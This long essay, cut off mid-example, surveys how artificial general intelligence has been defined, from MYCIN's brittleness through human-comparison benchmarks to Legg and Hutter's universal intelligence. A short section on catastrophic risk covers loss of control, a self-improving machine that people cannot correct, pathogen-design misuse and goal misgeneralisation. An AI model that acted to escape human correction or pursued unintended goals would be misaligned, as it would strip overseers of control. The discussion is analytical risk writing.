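# Defining General AI by Breadth and Robustness, and What the Definition Says About Catastrophic Risk

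## Where the terms narrow, brittle and general come from

Researchers have never agreed on what "general" means in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most definitions compare the machine with people. Some researchers instead compare it with narrow AI, which performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks, and call a system general when it overcomes those limits.

Deep Blue, a computer IBM built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played draughts. By contrast, a chatbot of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, uses the same model to draft contracts, translate letters, fix code and explain chess openings.

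The chatbot is clearly the more general of the two, but sources disagree about whether it is general enough to be called general AI. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, listed chatbots next to chess programs as examples of "weak AI" in an entry from the time of GPT-4. IBM, in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, still applies the word "narrow" to nearly all current AI. Yet in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). A notice for a radio programme, KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), distinguishes AI that finds a recipe or summarises a contract from AGI that writes the recipe, drafts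 the contract and drives the car, although chatbots were already writing recipes and drafting contracts years ago.

This confusion raises two questions. The first is whether to define general AI as the opposite of narrow and brittle AI, rather than by comparison with humans. The second is whether the AI that met this definition would also be the AI that could cause a catastrophe. Both depend on what "narrow" and "brittle" mean, and the two words began as different criticisms.

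### Expert systems and the word "brittle"

"Brittle" entered the debate through expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge, usually as a long list of if-then rules. They were the commercial hope of AI in the 1980s. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) examined one of the best known, MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on meningitis and infections of the blood. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action, and the program carried out the action if the pattern matched what the physician had typed in. On the cases it was built for, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

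McCarthy then described what happened when a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. The program had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death.

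By "brittle" McCarthy meant two faults. Expert systems were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned, and they usually could not detect when a problem was beyond them. MYCIN had both faults, with different consequences. When a user entered the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response". The message was no help, but it did not mislead the physician, who would know to look elsewhere. The cholera prescription came with no such warning. McCarthy thought that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea anyway, and that MYCIN did reasonably well so long as its user supplied the common sense. The harm MYCIN could do therefore depended partly on the people around it. The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed on this point. Some would have sold MYCIN to doctors if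 someone kept its database current, while others thought it nowhere near fit for use because it could not detect its own limits.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's complaint and generalized it. They used brittleness to mean software's failure on problems its builders did not foresee. They argued that people cope better because, when their specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on general knowledge, which is weaker but applies more widely, and then on analogy. A doctor with no idea what to do next might picture the disease as an enemy in war and think of containing it. Their remedy was Cyc, a ten-year project to enter a vast number of everyday facts into a machine. In 1986 the computer scientist John Holland proposed a different remedy, learning. His classifier systems kept a population of condition-action rules, strengthened the ones that led to success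 and bred new rules from them.

Neither remedy worked as hoped. Some twenty years later, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel judged that the knowledge in Cyc covered only a small part of what a mind needs, and that classifier systems had typically had severe performance problems. Definitions of general AI still divide over whether a machine should already know a great deal, as Lenat's group wanted, or be able to learn what it lacks, as Holland wanted.

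### How "narrow AI" and "AGI" became a pair

Another complaint was that the programs were narrow, meaning that each did only one thing. In a 1991 interview that TechRadar revisited, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said people were creating systems that could "emulate human intelligence within a narrow domain". He later used "narrow AI" as the opposite of "strong AI".

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a warning about war from outside AI research. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) uses the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industry or military operations. Gubrud chose this human standard with danger in mind, arguing that people limit the scale of war because they tire, make mistakes and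 resist being herded into senseless fighting. Machines that could fill every post, from running a mine to planning a battle, would remove that limit and leave a war machine that obeys immediately.

Gubrud's argument requires less than the definition suggests, though. It requires only that a war economy no longer depend on people for any job, which is a condition on the range of tasks machines can do. Gubrud gave the first definition by human comparison but doubted that machines would ever match the human profile. Gubrud said that the systems need not be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to their use, and expected real ones to develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

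The phrase did not catch on until others came up with it again. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which he had thought of independently of Gubrud, according to TIME. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gave two reasons for not using Kurzweil's term "strong AI". Its natural opposite, "weak AI", was a poor description of a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine really has a mind. The new name also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

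Pennachin and Goertzel defined the two terms side by side. Narrow AI shows intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. AGI solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself autonomously. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, Voss (2002) instead described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume, described a general-purpose capability that includes generalising to fundamentally new areas. A machine that started with a thousand skills and never gained another would fit Pennachin and Goertzel's definition of AGI well but the other two descriptions badly.

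Human ability remained a standard for general intelligence. Although Goertzel (2007) disliked the term "human-level intelligence", the list of abilities that Pennachin and Goertzel drew up for AGI begins with solving general problems "in the same sense that a human can". But they also observed that human intelligence is "not all that general", since much of it serves vision, movement and social life, and people must resort to slow methods such as mathematics for many other tasks. Goertzel concluded that no real system will be totally general, though some are more general than others. If that is right, "general", like "tall", means little until someone names a comparison or a threshold.

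### Two contrasts in one phrase

None of these definitions from the 2000s mentions brittleness. The phrase "narrow, brittle AI" combines two criticisms that are easy to confuse because both applied to the expert systems of the 1980s.

A system is narrow or broad depending on its breadth, which is how many kinds of task it can already do. It is brittle if its performance on a task falls sharply after a small change in conditions, and robust if it keeps performing well. Both narrow and broad systems can be either brittle or robust, so there are four combinations.

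| | Brittle | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | MYCIN, given a case of cholera | Stockfish, a chess program, against a new opponent |
| **Broad** | GPT-6 Astra, moved from one test set-up to another | A person who moves to a foreign country |

Stockfish plays only chess, but by the late 2010s no human could beat it, whatever the position or style of play. That robustness is limited to the rules it was programmed with. If someone changed how the knight moves, Stockfish could not play correctly until a programmer rewrote it. Anyone who calls a system robust therefore needs to specify which changes it can withstand.

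GPT-6 Astra is a less clear-cut case. The ARC Prize organisation ran the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a player must work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society reports a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and the format of a test, and the second one preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same both times, so the change in harness raised the score by about 37 points. That looks like a mild case of brittleness, because a person who lost their notes after every move would do worse too, and it is fair to doubt that the change was small.

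People are the standard example for the last box, a mind that is both broad and robust, but they don't fit it perfectly. The teaching notes in Middlesex University's *AI and Brittleness* state that "People aren't brittle." Pennachin and Goertzel, however, note that most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract and far better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. That performance is brittle by the definition above. Breadth and robustness are both sliding scales, and the boxes mark only their extremes.

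People often confuse brittleness with jaggedness, which means very uneven ability across tasks. A jagged system does some hard things but fails at others that people find easy. EBSCO noted that GPT-4 wrote fluent prose but could not play high-level chess. It played badly however one set up the board, so its weakness was a lack of range. A brittle model would play well from ordinary positions but fail when someone wrote the moves in a different notation.

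### Transfer and distribution shift

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do now. Transfer is using what it learned on some tasks to do or learn different ones, as when a chess player picks up a related game quickly. A smartphone has breadth without transfer, since its calculator doesn't use anything learned from its maps. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, had little of either despite its name. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi by breaking a goal into ever smaller subgoals until simple rules could handle each one. Pennachin and Goertzel said these were not general problems, because the program learned nothing from them.

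In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. The technical term for changed conditions is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. Legionnaires' disease was such a shift for MYCIN, even though people wrote the program's rules by hand instead of training it. More precisely, then, robustness means maintaining performance under a stated set of distribution shifts.

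In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. Suppose a delivery robot learns its job in buildings where the post room is always beside the lift. In a new building where the post room is elsewhere, its robust navigation may still take it to the lift, where it leaves the parcels.

### Catastrophic risk and three routes to it

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or worse. AI could cause such harm in three ways, which differ in what the machine must be able to do.

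Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. This worry is older than the terms "narrow" and "general". jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1964 imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His definition covers every intellectual activity, but the chain of improvement uses only machine design, so a system that excels only at that might be enough to start it.

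Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of AI. The system does what its user wants, and the user supplies whatever the system lacks. A program that could only design dangerous viruses would be as narrow as Deep Blue, but it could still help a group that wanted to start a pandemic.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, from a system that people could have corrected or switched off had they noticed the fault in time. MYCIN's cholera prescription is a small example. The same kind of error could kill many people in software that runs a power grid or warns of missile attack, especially when events move too fast for a person to step in as McCarthy's physician would have. Gubrud feared something similar, an arms race that leaves less and less time for warning and decision. Brittleness makes such accidents more likely, but a brittle system would not count as general under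 a definition that requires robustness.

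## Defining general AI by comparison with humans

Most definitions of AGI require human parity, meaning performance equal to that of a stated group of humans on a stated set of tasks. The best-known definitions choose different groups and tasks, so a system can meet one definition but not another.

### Paid work, percentiles and test batteries

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test a system against this definition, someone would have to list the kinds of paid work, decide how much each counts, and compare the system with human workers at all of them. The result could depend on whether work is counted by occupations, hours or wages.

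It is also unclear whether "work" includes plumbing and nursing. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind review of nine definitions, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) guessed that it does not, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They approved of basing the definition on what a system can do rather than how it works. But they pointed out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. A system also produces economic value only once someone uses it, so one that could do most office jobs might fail the test for as long as the law prohibited its use.

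"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems on a grid, with one axis separating narrow systems from general ones and the other ranking performance. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It does not have to perform physical tasks. The comparison includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a system's English essays with those of fluent, literate people.

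On this grid, Deep Blue is Exceptional but narrow. The ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only Emerging, meaning about as good as an unskilled person. It could write a short essay as well as the median skilled adult, but was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI". No public system had reached that level at the time. They matched OpenAI's standard to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent.

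*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, explains how to build the set of tasks that the grid lacked. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning, memory and social cognition. Testers would give a system private tasks that it could not have seen in training, give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, and report what share of the people the system beat on each faculty. So far this is a plan, and the three profiles of results in the paper are for hypothetical systems.

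The follow-up also changes the comparison group to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This lowers the standard for rare skills. A system could translate Finnish poetry worse than any professional and still beat nearly everyone in such a sample, because few of them would know Finnish.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* and scored real systems. Their standard is a well-educated adult: an AGI must at least equal such a person in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built by analysing a century of test results to see which abilities vary together. Ten broad abilities are worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. Each ability's points are split among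 narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules.

Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available, since there is no fixed exam. Graders should reword questions in case the developer trained the system on the originals.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
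|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
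| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories, and neither earned any of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues still list only these two models on their project page, so it has no scores for 2026 systems. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

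### Which people, and which tasks?

The charter refers only to "humans", which could mean the average worker or the best one. In *The Relativity of AGI*, a mathematical study of whether AGI has a coherent definition, Majumdar (2026) objects to any standard based on humans. People differ in education, culture and the tools they have, and there is no standard list of human tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one level, and no fixed allowance of time or equipment. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

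*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined how much the choice of definition matters by judging one claim under five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed under definitions based on task performance alone. It failed under the Levels grid, the ten-ability battery and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns. It could not be judged under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that the machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, but the split is easy to explain, because the claim takes the well-educated adult as its standard from Hendrycks's group and omits most of the tests that this adult is supposed to pass.

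A definition becomes testable when it states which people, tasks and conditions the comparison uses, as the definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both do. But the person it describes may be unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. A historian who has forgotten calculus would score below 100, and a deaf mathematician would lose most of the points for auditory processing. Nobody would say that either of them lacks general intelligence, so a machine with a similar gap might not lack it either.

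Tools raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The choice can change scores a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's 37-point jump on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

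### Are humans general?

Even a carefully chosen group of people may be the wrong standard if human ability is itself specialised. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered for survival. They use this to explain Moravec's paradox, in which walking is easier than chess for people but harder for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, would lose to a program that is not particularly hard to write, so in their view he is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

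Pennachin and Goertzel made a similar point in the 2000s, but it has since become a public dispute. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis argued that brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people never have enough of these. They argued that people have the lifespan and attention to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

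Neither standard is much use for sorting real systems. If general ability had to cover a large share of all possible problems, no machine could ever have it. Goldfeder's group make this point themselves, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. Hassabis's standard excludes very little, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory can also compute anything computable. The useful comparison is how general systems are under realistic limits. A person can learn chess, plumbing and Portuguese within a few years, and Deep Blue could learn none of them. That makes people more general than Deep Blue, even if both can handle only a tiny fraction of the problems that are mathematically possible.

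The paper's alternative to AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. The measure is how fast the system acquires new skills. Goldfeder's group expect specialized models to outperform general ones, because a model that must both fold laundry and predict protein structures will probably do each task worse than a model built for that task alone.

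This proposal relies on comparison with humans more than its critique of AGI would suggest. It requires a system to exceed people at any task they can do, which is a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. Goldfeder's group reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. But measuring how fast a system learns also requires choosing which tasks it should learn, and the paper does not specify which tasks outside the human range count as useful. The proposal's main change is to measure learning instead of existing skill, and that change does not depend on whether humans are general.

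### When one ability is missing

A machine can be far better than people in most respects and still miss parity because of a single gap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90 overall but zero for storing memories. It would have a kind of amnesia, so its users would have to explain everything again in each conversation. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

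Developers can hide such a gap, for instance by pasting an entire codebase into the model's working memory each time because it cannot remember the code from yesterday. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create a "brittle illusion of general capability". The warning seems fair for work that takes weeks, since the accumulated notes eventually become too long to handle, but the user may never notice the gap in a task that takes an hour.

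How much a weakness counts depends on the scoring rule. The Levels grid requires a given performance on *most* tasks, so a system can fall short on some and still qualify. In the follow-up by Burnell's group, however, a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates GPT-5's score of 57%, which came from an ordinary average that lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The paper combines a range of averages, from lenient to severe, and GPT-5 scores about 24%. The test results are the same, so the drop comes entirely from a judgement about how much one weakness should matter.

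Amnesia matters a great deal to an employer who wants a full replacement for a colleague, but it may matter much less to someone worried about catastrophe. Hendrycks's group names several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including "pandemic AI", which can create new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without people. Neither needs every ability the score measures, such as telling which of two notes is higher, so a system can be dangerous while still well short of 100 points.

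### What the human standard is good for

The main defence of the human standard is that there is no other agreed example of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Using that example spares them from inventing a list of abilities and gives them tests that psychologists have refined for decades. Burnell and colleagues start from human cognition for similar reasons, but they expect that some human faculties won't matter in machines and that machines will have some that humans lack. The lack of another example is a good reason to base a first list of abilities on people, but a weaker reason to make human performance the pass mark.

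Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a related distinction between how good a system is and how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that basis, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Morris and colleagues also separate the two but think AGI requires a minimum of both. They argue that a model that writes code and does sums unreliably is not yet good enough at enough things.

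The human level is a less arbitrary threshold for judging how AI will affect people. An employer can replace a worker once a machine does the job as well, which is why Morris's group link AGI to widespread replacement of labour. But replacement also depends on cost. A machine that matched an accountant but cost ten times as much would replace few accountants. Hendrycks's group reserve the name "replacement AI" for systems that do almost everything, including physical work, both better and more cheaply than people.

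The same reasoning applies to control, since people can correct a machine more easily while they can still follow what it is doing. Morris's group note that some researchers link AGI with extreme risk partly because it could outwit humans in many domains and push them out of key roles. Gubrud's war economy, run without people, is an early version of this worry. The comparison with humans is essential in these cases because the risk depends on the balance of power between machines and people.

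Speed can upset that balance even if a machine's abilities stay the same. Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did things Goertzel could do alone, but did them faster. A thousand copies of such a system could outpace any team that tried to check their work, even if each copy stayed at human level. Burnell's group therefore wants testers to measure response speed as well as the ten faculties.

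### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing and then said that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He did not apply the definition that has been in OpenAI's charter since 2018. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

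Within days, Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such announcement of the year, and he had based the first on different evidence, the popularity of AI agents. Nvidia also had a commercial interest. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 to come. That interest does not make Huang wrong, but Aguilera Briones argues that people should judge a definition partly by who wrote it and who gains from the verdict, and Huang gave no definition to judge.

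Other people supplied the missing definitions, but they disagreed. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applied a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier, which required AI to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Astra met that definition, but many systems that researchers have long called narrow might meet it too. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, a standard that today's models don't meet.

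Economists looked for evidence in financial markets. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains that real interest rates should rise if explosive growth were coming, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and firms have more reason to borrow. Markets did not react to Huang's announcement, which is evidence of what investors expect but only weak evidence of what Astra can do.

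The AGI Society made the most systematic attempt, checking Astra's results against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. For some of the oldest, such as Turing's imitation game, it could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, though the test's makers warn that even a perfect result would not prove AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus responded to Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had devised earlier. It has ten very different tasks, and success at eight or more would count as strong evidence of generality.

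Without a definition, it was also hard to tell which system the claims were about. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system has them all. People can say "AGI has arrived" without specifying whether they mean one system or several. Hendrycks's test requires a single system to earn all 100 points.

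The confusion had few immediate legal consequences. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government review of the model Brockman had mentioned was voluntary, and that Europe had no check before release. If OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had still depended on the term AGI, the two companies would have needed to settle what it meant.

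## Breadth: measuring how many kinds of task a system can do

Anyone measuring breadth without using people as the standard must still decide which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. One proposal is to count every task that a computer could set. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter called their formula for this universal intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses each part of that phrase mathematically.

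### A score over every computable environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed repeatedly, and the agent wins the coins if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn from its rewards that "one head" is usually the best guess, and to change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

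The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

μ stands for an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer can simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The total reward in any environment cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

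The environments have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weighted them by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

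The formula does not refer to people. Its tasks come from the set of possible programs, the weights from the lengths of those programs, and the results from the rewards. Legg told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that "we are not trying to define intelligence in the human sense", and described human intelligence as one case of something broader. A person would have a score like any other agent, but Legg and Hutter did not know whether it would be high. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, so some learning programs might do better.

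Deep Blue would score very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight, and the machine would get little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and tries a random action a tenth of the time. This program would play chess very badly, but it would score higher than Deep Blue because it could exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. That ranking fits the ordinary meaning of "narrow", but it also means that a high score doesn't show what a system can do at its best.

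### What the score depends on

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. A tester could approximate universal intelligence by generating many programs at random, running the agent in the environment each one describes, and weighting the results by program length. The reply defends the definition well, but two testers who chose different approximations could rank the same systems differently, which is the problem the formula was supposed to remove.

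The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. If the machine had a built-in command for chess, a program that describes chess would be very short, so chess would have a large weight. Switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by no more than a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

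Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter. For any strategy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives almost all the weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the strategy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On that machine, doing nothing earns very nearly the highest possible score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but the same method produces another machine on which its score is almost zero.

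Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. But no one has found a satisfactory rule for which machines are natural. One researcher tried to pick them out mathematically and proved that the method had no solution. Someone using this definition therefore still has to choose a machine, just as someone using a definition based on people has to choose which people, though the choice of machine depends less on human culture.

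Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that if Occam's razor is used, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A computer uses about 100 bits to store a dozen letters of text. Describing a hospital or a power grid would presumably take far more, so an agent's performance there would hardly affect its score.

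### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics claim that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out universal intelligence. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) summarises these theorems as showing that no algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems of a given type, if every problem counts equally.

Suppose, for example, that a program has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess the next one. If all four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, then 0001 is as likely as 0000, and either guess will be right half the time. No method can do better, because the first three digits carry no information about the fourth.

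This result depends on the assumption that every problem counts equally. Nearly all long sequences are patternless, so an average over all of them mostly measures how well a method guesses noise. Lattimore and Hutter show that some methods do beat others when structured problems count for more. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. If so, the theorems may do little to limit machine learning in practice.

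They do not apply to universal intelligence either, because its weights are unequal. Legg and Hutter gave this reply themselves, though they allowed that someone might prove a different theorem that limits the scores of real machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues still classify universal intelligence as "not feasible". They combine the theorems with the argument that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a good reason not to expect a system to excel at everything. It is a weaker objection to Legg and Hutter's score, because an agent could concentrate on the simple environments, to which the score gives nearly all the weight. A measure can also be useful even if no system can reach the top of its scale.

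Both sides of the public dispute about general intelligence accept part of the argument about resources. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. The theorems rule out a system that is better than all others across every possible task, weighted equally. They leave open whether one system could be better than all others, and people, at every task anyone wants done.

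### Separating generality from capability

If resources are limited, it is more practical to ask whether a system can handle all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) built a measure on this idea in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, to separate how much a system can do from how evenly it performs across kinds of task.

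Two imaginary agents both average 0.625 over six tasks, but the second seems more general when their answers are compared question by question. It answers the easy questions reliably and fails mainly on the hard ones, while the first fails every question of one particular kind, including the easy ones. The task averages hide this gap because those questions are scattered over several tasks. Judged by the averages, the first agent looks more general, since it gets some marks on every task and the second fails two completely.

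Their measure therefore starts from a graph, with the difficulty of the tasks, h, along the bottom and the agent's success rate at each difficulty, from 0 to 1, up the side. Four quantities follow from it:

- Capability is the area under the curve.
- M is the integral of difficulty times success, so a success on a hard task adds more to M than a success on an easy one.
- Spread is √(2M − capability²).
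- Generality is 1 divided by spread.

For a given capability, M is smallest when the agent solves all the easiest tasks and no others. In that case, 2M equals the square of capability, the spread is 0 and generality is infinite. The spread grows as the agent fails more of the easier tasks and solves harder ones instead.

Three hypothetical agents attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. Agent A solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above it. Agent B solves half the tasks at every level. Agent C fails everything below 5 and solves everything above it.

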